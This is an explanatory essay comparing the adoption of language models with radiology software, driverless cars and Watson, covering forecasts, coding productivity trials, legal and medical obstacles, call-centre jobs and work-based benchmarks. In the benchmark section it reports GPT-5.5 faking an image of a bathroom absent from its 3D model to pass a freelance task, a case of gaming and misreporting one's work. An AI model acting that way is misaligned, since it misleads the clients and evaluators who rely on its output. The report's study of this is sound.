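The history of radiology software, driverless cars and Watson is a good guide to only some uses of language models. A hospital that wants a language model to diagnose patients faces most of the obstacles that slowed radiology software, but a programmer who wants one to write a short script faces almost none. Researchers disagree about how much of the economy faces these obstacles and whether far more capable models would remove them.

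### The case for slow change

The best-known argument for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean that AI's effects will be small. The prediction is their median outcome, and they give no probabilities for it.

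Their argument depends on separating four stages, which Narayanan (2026) sets out in the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* First, researchers build a more capable model. Developers then turn it into a product, such as a coding agent, which uses a language model to write, run and correct software. Next, people learn to use the product well. Finally, organisations change their jobs, rules and structure to suit it. Narayanan expects this last stage to take decades and thinks it has hardly begun.

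Electricity went through the same stages. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine drove all the machines through belts and gears. Owners who only replaced the engine with electric power were disappointed. It took about 40 years to work out that electricity could power machines anywhere on the floor, which let owners rearrange the whole factory around an assembly line.

Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life*, published in Second Thoughts, discusses Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. The cars also improved through practice, but they had to practise on real roads, which took two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor think much valuable work is more like driving than chess, because developers find out what goes wrong only when people use the product.

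They also distrust test scores. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at recalling. Watson's quiz victory was misleading for a similar reason.

More recently, Narayanan's team compared models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen dramatically, but reliability by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes giving consistent results, coping with small changes, recognising mistakes and avoiding irreversible damage.

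An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a company could give it only those. Or it might fail at each task three times in ten, which would leave it only a 3% chance of doing the same task correctly ten times in a row. Both agents would get the same score on the benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined.

Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can't be general-purpose, automated and suitable for high-stakes work at once. The medical and driving cases fit this rule. IDx-DR and Waymo's cars do high-stakes work without a person in charge, but each does only one job. A general chatbot can suggest a diagnosis for almost anything, but a doctor has to check it. The rule describes current products, though, and reliability may improve faster once more developers measure it.

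Mousa reaches a similar conclusion from radiology. Mousa expects software to create more human work in its first years in jobs with varied tasks, serious consequences and demand that rises as the work gets cheaper, but accepts that a sharp increase in capability could change this. Parts of the argument apply poorly to language models. Radiology long needed a separate program for nearly every question, whereas one language model can attempt thousands of different tasks. Cheaper reading of scans also doesn't explain the recent growth in their number, so radiology is weak evidence that rising demand will protect other jobs.

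### The case for fast change

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, takes the opposing view. It predicted that within two to ten years AI would enter a loop of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps build better AI, which is better still at building its successor. The resulting models would be so capable that today's lists of what AI can't do would no longer matter. The group had earlier written *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build systems far beyond human ability.

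Even without such a loop, language models differ from the earlier technologies in ways that favour faster change. They are general, so a company that uses one to write reports can immediately try it on contracts. Newman suggests that such a flexible technology might adapt to existing jobs, so organisations wouldn't need to rearrange the work first, as factory owners had to.

Many uses of language models also need no approval. Stanford Medicine (2025) points out that a chatbot offering mental health support can reach millions of people without anyone having shown that it is safe or accurate, because the FDA's authority doesn't extend to many kinds of health software. In California, by contrast, a robotaxi company needs approval before it can carry paying passengers.

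The AI Futures Project also doubts that fear of errors will hold companies back. Its example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Grok went offline briefly, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions. The episode shows that a faulty model can reach a very large number of users with little to prevent it, but it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose prediction of slow adoption concerns tasks where errors have serious consequences.

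Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied to several such arguments in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They distinguish access from use, and wide use in a serious profession from serious use. For example, a survey found that most American doctors used AI, but that figure included doctors who used it only to transcribe dictated notes.

The strongest argument for fast change is that AI companies can use their own models without having to persuade a hospital, insurer or city council. Their engineers can start using a better model at once, and if it speeds up their research, the next model arrives sooner, even if the rest of the economy has barely adopted the last one. The earlier technologies didn't speed up their own development in this way, since Watson's cancer advice didn't help IBM build a better Watson and robotaxis can't write their own software.

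Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many obstacles lie outside the software, so better software can't remove them. A new medicine needs trials that may involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years, no matter how capable the system that designed it is. Similarly, even a perfect driving program would have to cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to prove it was safe on the road.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can yet do research unaided. Their list of essays, *at a glance*, includes one from August 2026 called *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. That essay draws on only two case studies, and models change so quickly that its finding may not stay true for long.

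The reply works for drug trials and road deaths but not for every obstacle. Software that reads scans without a doctor was rare in the 2010s partly because few programs were good enough, and better models remove that kind of obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. The blogger oliviahelens similarly argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that doesn't mean they will stay gradual.

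### Which obstacles apply to which uses

Rare errors matter most when they do serious, irreversible damage. They also determine how much testing a product needs. By the same arithmetic as for cars, a company needs about 3,000 tries in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 tries. A language model can produce 3,000 answers in an afternoon. Where one bad answer in 1,000 is acceptable, the testing obstacle that held up driverless cars for a decade almost disappears, provided that somebody can tell which answers are bad.

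A language model saves time only if checking its answers is quicker than doing the task without it, and checking can take as much work as the task itself. In Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026), the radiologist Andrew Moriarity compares AI in health care to self-driving cars in about 2010, which "needed twice as many people as a normal car to drive".

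When the law or an employer requires a professional to sign the result, the professional can still use the software. Radiologists use hundreds of programs this way. But the requirement prevents the software from replacing the professional, and it limits the time saved, because a conscientious signer has to read what the software produced.

Waymo needs depots in every city, and hospitals have to buy radiology software and connect it to their records, but one person with a phone can start using a chatbot without asking anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor think this easier access has sped up diffusion only slightly, because people still have to learn what the software is good for. They note that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose them on a given day. But they report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing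 the model automatically. By changing the product, OpenAI removed the need to choose for all its users at once, but no company can end a shortage of depots that way.

| Use | Harm from an error | Checking the output | Who is responsible | Can one person start alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Small before release, because developers can restore an earlier version; possibly large in a live system | Automatic tests catch many faults, but miss some security holes | The developer or employer; no licence needed | Usually |
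| Customer service | Often just a refund or an annoyed customer, but one fault can affect thousands | Fairly easy, because managers can read a sample and customers complain | The company | No, the company has to install it |
| Legal filing | A client may lose the case | Quotations are quick to check, but the quality of an argument is hard to judge | The lawyer, or people who represent themselves | Yes, for a draft; advising others may be illegal |
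| Medical diagnosis | Possibly death | Often slow, and some conditions have no definitive test | Usually the doctor | A patient can, but a hospital department normally can't |

Customer service resembles robotaxis in that one company controls the whole process, keeps the savings and bears the losses from mistakes. Chatbots can also pass difficult cases to employees, just as robotaxis can get help from remote staff. But a confused chatbot doesn't endanger people on the road, as a robotaxi can by blocking an ambulance, so a company can automate the easy cases long before the software can handle the hard ones.

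#### Law

Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) examine the legal profession in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*. One obstacle is that American laws forbid people to practise law without a licence. New York has a tick-box form for people sued over debts, but it asks whether they wish to invoke "laches", a doctrine about unreasonable delay that few of them have probably heard of. Upsolve, a charity, trained volunteers to help people with the form and went to court to protect the scheme. A federal judge sided with Upsolve, but an appeals court overturned the order because the judge had applied the wrong legal test.

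More than 70% of people sued over debts lose because they never respond, so even mediocre advice might help many of them. An organisation that offered them advice from a language model would risk fines or prosecution, because nobody yet knows whether the licensing laws cover such software. As with British X-rays, the rules protect people from bad advice but leave many with none. The comparison is imperfect because somebody who has been sued can already ask an ordinary chatbot what a legal term such as "laches" means.

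The other obstacles have no counterpart in radiology. If AI lets opposing lawyers each write twice as many motions, their clients may pay as much as before for the same result. A human judge still has to decide the case, so more paperwork could also mean longer waits. Curl and colleagues compare this with the arrival of digital documents. These made evidence easier to search, but large American companies' average litigation costs rose from $66 million a year in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. The increase suggests that language models could spread quickly through the legal profession without making it cheaper to win a case, although nobody has shown that digital documents caused it.

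#### Medicine

Medical diagnosis is the use most like the earlier cases. SmartBrief's *Healthcare AI's next challenge isn't adoption. It's reliability* describes a test of 31 language models on 100 real primary care cases, in which 29 specialists judged the right course of action. Even the best models made severe errors in 12 to 15 of every 100 cases. Newer models may do better, and doctors make severe errors too, so the figure means little without their rate on the same cases. But it is high enough that a hospital would be reckless to let those models work alone.

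Patients can use language models at home without anyone's approval, so the models may become common in medicine well before hospitals trust them. This didn't happen with radiology software because patients had no way to run it themselves.

### Coding as a test of the argument

Programmers need no licence and were among the first to adopt AI, yet it hasn't replaced them, which suggests that laws and licences are not the main cause of delay. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, explain this by arguing that writing code was never most of the job. Engineers also decide what to build, test it and take responsibility for the result, while AI has mostly sped up the writing of code.

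Narayanan estimates that writing code is about a third of the work. If AI made it instant and the rest took as long as before, the same engineers could complete 50% more projects (1 ÷ 2/3 = 1.5). Older studies found that developers spent anywhere from 9% to 61% of their time coding, which would put the gain between 10% and 156%. Evidence from actual use is consistent with a bottleneck, since one study found that coding agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases.

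Supervising the agents also takes effort. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Simon Willison, a well-known developer who says it leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 a.m. Radiologists had a similar experience with software that gave them more marks to check.

This is good evidence that people can adopt a technology quickly without becoming unnecessary, but weaker evidence about the future. A radiologist keeps a role partly because the law requires one, whereas most companies can legally release code that no human has read. Engineers at those companies keep their role because AI still makes serious mistakes and because their employers want someone to answer for the result. Better models would weaken the first reason. The second is a choice, which Narayanan and Kapoor openly recommend that societies enforce through law and professional norms. Evidence can therefore test only part of their claim that AI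 is normal technology, because the claim is partly a forecast and partly advice.

### Are the three cases a fair sample?

People remember Hinton's forecast, Musk's dates and Watson because the predictions were wrong. If ten technologies each attract a bold forecast and five arrive on time, writers who want to warn about hype will choose from the other five. A reader who hears only about those will conclude that bold forecasts always fail. Cautious forecasts are sometimes wrong too, as Gans's was about software that diagnoses a scan without a prompt, but they attract less ridicule.

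In all three cases, a mistake could kill someone, and people could not simply try the products at home. Adoption looks different in cases without those features.

Mousa mentions content moderation, the work of removing posts that break a platform's rules. Machines make 94% of these decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram, a far larger share than any hospital leaves to software. A wrong decision usually does limited harm, and the company can restore the post. The company also owns both the software and the platform, and it has far more posts than people could read. The percentages probably include many easy decisions about spam, so they don't show that moderators have lost 94% of their work.

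Machine translation also spread widely, because anyone can paste a letter or a menu into a free program, and a clumsy translation is often good enough. Narayanan uses it to support the other side of the argument. Software came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. Both readings are right. Translation software replaced few translators, at least by headcount, but it produced a huge number of translations that nobody would have paid for. Forecasts about use and jobs can therefore differ enormously for the same technology.

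Hurricane forecasting shows that a serious profession can adopt AI quickly. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025 and now ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools. A bad forecast can lead to deaths, and a human forecaster still issues the official one, much as a radiologist signs a report. But forecasters learn within days which forecast was right, while a radiologist may never learn about a missed cancer. Forecasters were also used to comparing several computer models, so adding another hardly changed their work.

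These examples suggest that adoption depends more on whether results can be checked quickly and easily than on whether a human signs off on them. That is encouraging for coding and much less so for law. But the three successes were hand-picked, as were the three failures, so neither set is a reliable sample. Nobody has a complete list of AI forecasts from which to calculate how often the bold ones come true.

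### Forecasting in stages

A forecaster can avoid some of Hinton's mistakes by estimating each stage separately. Suppose a company is developing an AI system to assess insurance claims, and the question is whether it will be in wide use within five years. All the numbers here are invented. The system has a 0.9 chance of passing its tests, a 0.6 chance of then working on real claims, a 0.5 chance of getting permission and a 0.6 chance that insurers adopt it. Multiplying gives

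0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 0.16

Somebody who looked only at the test would be 90% confident, but the chance of wide use is about one in six.

That answer is probably too low, because success at one stage makes success at later stages more likely. Regulators are more likely to permit a system that works well on real claims, and insurers are more likely to buy it. Each number should therefore be the chance of success given that all the earlier stages went well, but people tend to consider each obstacle on its own.

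| Stage | Each obstacle considered alone | Given success so far |
|---|---|---|
| Passes its tests | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Works on real claims | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gets permission | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Insurers adopt it | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| All four | 0.16 | 0.30 |

The multiplication also assumes only one route to wide use. With the revised numbers, the chance that the system works but regulators refuse permission is 0.16 (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3). If half of those systems spread anyway, as tools for a human assessor who signs each decision, that adds 0.08 and brings the total to about 0.38. Some products also skip a stage. Watson for Oncology and computer-aided detection both spread without proof that they helped patients.

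A forecaster can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. If each of ten stages has a 0.9 chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 0.35. A forecaster who leaves stages out, as Hinton did with radiology, makes the outcome look too likely.

The same problem arises with real forecasts. The *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander estimated a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and he separately estimated how long it would then take to spread. A commenter on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, combined the two estimates and got a 1 in 16 chance that AI would replace half of knowledge-work jobs by 2030, which implies a 1 in 4 chance of it spreading that fast. But if AI did become so capable by 2027, it would probably be improving unusually quickly, and it might spread unusually quickly too.

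Separating the stages shows which ones a forecaster knows too little about to predict, even when the numbers are doubtful. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a forecast for the years to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with Kokotajlo about a great deal, call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about AI's effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo has acknowledged this.

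## How fast language models have been put to use

Language models have reached users far faster than radiology software or driverless cars did, and many programmers no longer want to work without them. Finished output, however, has grown slowly. In studies from 2025 and 2026, large gains on a single task repeatedly led to much smaller gains in the finished product, much as faster detection did little to shorten a radiologist's day.

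### Trying a model and relying on it

Generative AI, which produces text, pictures or code, reached about 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market release, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The personal computer and the internet both took longer. The comparison slightly favors AI, because a family in 1985 had to buy a computer, whereas most people who tried ChatGPT already owned a device they could use it on. Even so, robotaxis have not spread nearly as quickly.

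Such counts include people who hardly ever use a model. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites a survey that found 46% of American adults used language models at work by mid-2025, but that figure too may include occasional users.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 report that put AI adoption among software developers at 90%, and a 2026 survey in which over 70% said they used AI daily. In 2024, by contrast, only about half of radiologists used AI at all. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes an analysis of 30 million contributions by about 160,000 developers, which found that AI helped write around a third of new American software functions by the end of 2024.

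*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) is based on usage records for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. More than 10% of users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an expert more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold, though that share may have been very small to begin with.

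Nearly everyone inside OpenAI uses Codex, while use elsewhere is lower and uneven. Some of the measures are hard to interpret. The median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times more text with AI in June 2026 than in November 2025, but presumably did not do 13 times more legal work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations, not individuals, to be slow to adopt AI, so growth in the number of users can't refute their prediction.

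### Two trials of experienced programmers

An early randomised trial found that AI coding tools slowed developers down. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 developers from major open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. With the tools of early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though the developers had expected to work faster.

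This looks a lot like what happened in radiology. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment also took slightly longer with an accurate model, and users of computer-aided detection valued a program that brought little or no benefit. But 16 people working on projects they already knew are a narrow sample, and the tools changed quickly.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change, so chance could explain either result.

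METR considers these numbers unreliable because more developers refused to take part, even at $50 an hour, rather than do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they kept some tasks out of the trial. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time on half of them and saves no time on the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI helps with, AI helps with only a third of the tasks left in the trial, and the measured saving is 17%.

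The lower pay, down from $150 an hour in the first trial, may also have discouraged people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task took. METR thinks its developers were probably benefiting more from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

Whatever the true figure is, these programmers responded to AI differently from Watson's users. A doctor at Jupiter Medical Center told IBM that the hospital couldn't use Watson for most cases, whereas the programmers turned down paid work rather than give up their AI tools. Their refusal shows that they rely on AI, but not that it makes them faster, because the first group also thought AI would help.

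### A company that doubled its pull requests

Developers submit finished changes to a program as pull requests, which colleagues normally review before merging them into the shared code. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per person within a year. He and colleagues obtained the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

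| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed in each | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Almost nothing changed when the target was announced, but the company reached it in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising over months of use.

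It is less clear how much of the doubling AI caused. The researchers compared each developer with their own earlier output and with colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same month, and they attribute a rise of 46% to AI at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two other statistical methods estimated the average effect of adoption at only about 14% and 18%, and neither estimate was significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. That is plausible, but the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

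The changes got bigger, so engineers don't seem to have been splitting one change into two to meet a target. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise either. But a reversal is a crude sign of poor quality, and code that is merely hard to maintain may cause no trouble for years.

The company ran short of reviewers. The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. Radiology departments had the same problem as scans multiplied, but the software company was free to give much of the checking to AI, and it approved many changes without comment.

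AI helped far less with old code. Output rose by 44% in codebases created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% rise could be due to chance. METR's first trial also used mature projects, which may partly explain why its developers slowed down.

The company was close to an ideal case, with many new projects and no limit on spending, and the paper treats its result as an upper bound. Spending on the main tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, when it came to about $19 per pull request.

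### Where the gain is lost between code and product

A pull request is not yet a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, through three generations of AI coding tools. The first completed lines as the developer typed, the second was an agent that worked alongside the developer, and the third worked alone on an assigned task. The study matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had the tools.

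| Stage of production | Output with all three tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180%, and releases by 30%. The 2.5-fold rise in pull requests is not far from the doubling at He's company, so the two studies agree more closely than their headline results suggest. Demirer and colleagues followed the process through to releases, whereas He and colleagues measured only the middle of it.

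The largest loss comes at the top of the table, before anyone reviews the code. Agents probably write longer code for the same change, so lines of code are not a good measure of work. Further down the table, people have to read the changes, decide which to include in the product, and prepare a version that customers can install.

Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of what arrives from the stage before and the human effort needed to use it. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two count equally (an assumption made here to keep the numbers simple), the formula is

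output = (½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the incoming work, *H* is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling *A* raises output to 1.21. Making *A* infinite raises it only to 1.26. After the first doubling, almost the only way to ship more is to have people do their part faster, or to let AI do that part too.

Counting releases may understate the benefit, because a team that releases a new version every month can keep that schedule and put more into each version. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data can't distinguish these explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies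 write for their own use, which can be very valuable even with only ten users.

This is the closest match to radiology in the evidence on language models. One step became much faster but the steps around it did not, so the whole process sped up far less than that step did. Unlike in radiology, adoption took only months.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

If AI is speeding up its own development, the effect should appear first inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) measures how much coding agents have sped up the company's research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help.

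| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. Their success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, which means watching for problems while a model learns, and 25% for writing the code that runs a finished model for its users.

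An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using if its failures are easy to spot. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, the agent's attempt takes half an hour to check, and a person has to start again if it failed. At a 46% success rate, the expected human time is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours, a saving of 29%. The saving is 62% at a 79% success rate and 8% at 25%. If checking took an hour, using the agent at a 25% success rate would waste time.

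The success rates and task lengths are a company's estimates for its own product. Researchers also choose what to give an agent, so the tasks may be easier to delegate than research in general. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agent work a day, and that OpenAI still describes humans as "central to AI development".

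The agents are uneven in the same way as radiology programs, which matched specialists on one question and could not attempt the next, but they came into use faster. Their success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, and a failed attempt normally wastes only some computing and a few hours of someone's time, so OpenAI could use them without the years of testing that Waymo needed. An unnoticed mistake could still spoil an experiment.

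### Call centres, freelancers and young workers

Customer service has had a forecast as bold as Hinton's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said customer support would be "totally gone" (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*).

Call centre employment worldwide is shrinking slowly. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts it at 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the 70 quarters tracked since 2009, only the last eight had lower employment than a year earlier, and the most recent fall was the steepest. Even so, the decline averages about 2% a year, which companies can achieve just by not replacing everyone who leaves.

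Timing alone can't show that AI is responsible, but a comparison with other office work gives better evidence. In middle-income countries, call centre work and other office work grew together until ChatGPT came out, and since then only the other office work has kept growing. Half of the workers who leave call centres in these countries move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. About one in nine moves to a better-paid job in technical support, customer success, or software and data.

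Call centre growth in the Philippines is only weak evidence against this. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*, citing Fortune, reports that employment in the country's call centre sector nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million. But most of that period came before ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022, and the total may include outsourced work other than answering customers.

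Both sets of figures could be right. The global decline began in rich countries, and AI may be helping to move the remaining work abroad. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that countries can trade labour more easily "when language can be traded more seamlessly". An earlier study found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised exports by 17.5%. If AI is helping to move work abroad, growth in the Philippines could continue for some time while the worldwide total falls.

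None of the three older cases looks like this. The number of radiologists grew, and Waymo is still too small to have much effect on the number of drivers. But Altman, like Hinton, reasoned from what software can do to what would happen to a whole occupation.

Freelancers have lost some work too. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study of 49,610 people who completed more than two million contracts on the freelance marketplace Upwork between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the work most exposed to language models. A freelancer's education, experience and ratings became less useful for predicting who got hired, while price became more useful. Some other work is growing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for projects involving AI, though both companies have an interest in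 that result.

The most worrying figures are for people starting out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, using American payroll records up to September 2025, that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% in relative terms, after allowing for changes that affected their whole employer. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The fall was concentrated in occupations where AI does the work instead of helping someone do it. It remained when the researchers left out technology companies, so a slump in that industry can't be the whole explanation. However, this was not an experiment, and other causes are possible. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, likewise suggest that AI may be slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment.

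Hospitals kept training radiologists despite Hinton's advice to stop. Employers who hire fewer beginners because of AI are, in effect, following that advice, and they will run short of experienced staff if the models improve less than they expect.

### Tests built from paid work

Some newer benchmarks use work that people were paid to do, which should make them better guides than a bar exam or a quiz. Two of the best known had very different results in 2025. On GDPval, an OpenAI test in which experts compare a model's work with a professional's, the best systems matched or beat professionals up to 47% of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects.

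The tests cover different kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes the index as 240 freelance projects worth more than $140,000 in total and representing over 6,000 hours of work, or about 25 hours each. Many involve 3D models, animation, architecture or audio, and an agent has to complete the whole project. A low score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would write a report.

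The score has risen quickly. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, ahead of its Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Stronger models have come out since. Unlike in coding, longer projects were no harder for the tested models than short ones. The models could finish some digital art in minutes but could not transcribe music.

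Both tests leave out much of what makes a job difficult. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect higher scores to correlate with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The tasks don't require working out what a vague client wants or dealing with a colleague who hasn't sent a file. Radiology tests had a similar gap when they gave the software one clear image and one question.

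Scoring the work is hard as well. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models. It then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human judges scored it at 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that wasn't in its 3D model. A judge had to open the 3D file to spot this, and an AI judge may not do that competently.

Progress on ordinary text work seems steadier. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers on how models handled over 6,000 job tasks. They found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. They chose tasks that a language model can attempt in text, so the result doesn't cover 3D models and animations, which are the hardest work in the index.

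A client also pays for failed attempts. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If every attempt had used the full amount, 240 attempts would have cost $36,000 and produced 38 acceptable results, or about $950 each, compared with an average of roughly $580 for the professionals. The client would also have had to inspect all 240 to find the acceptable ones. A client who knew beforehand which kinds of project suit the model would pay far less by starting with those, as Waymo started with the wide, dry streets around Phoenix.
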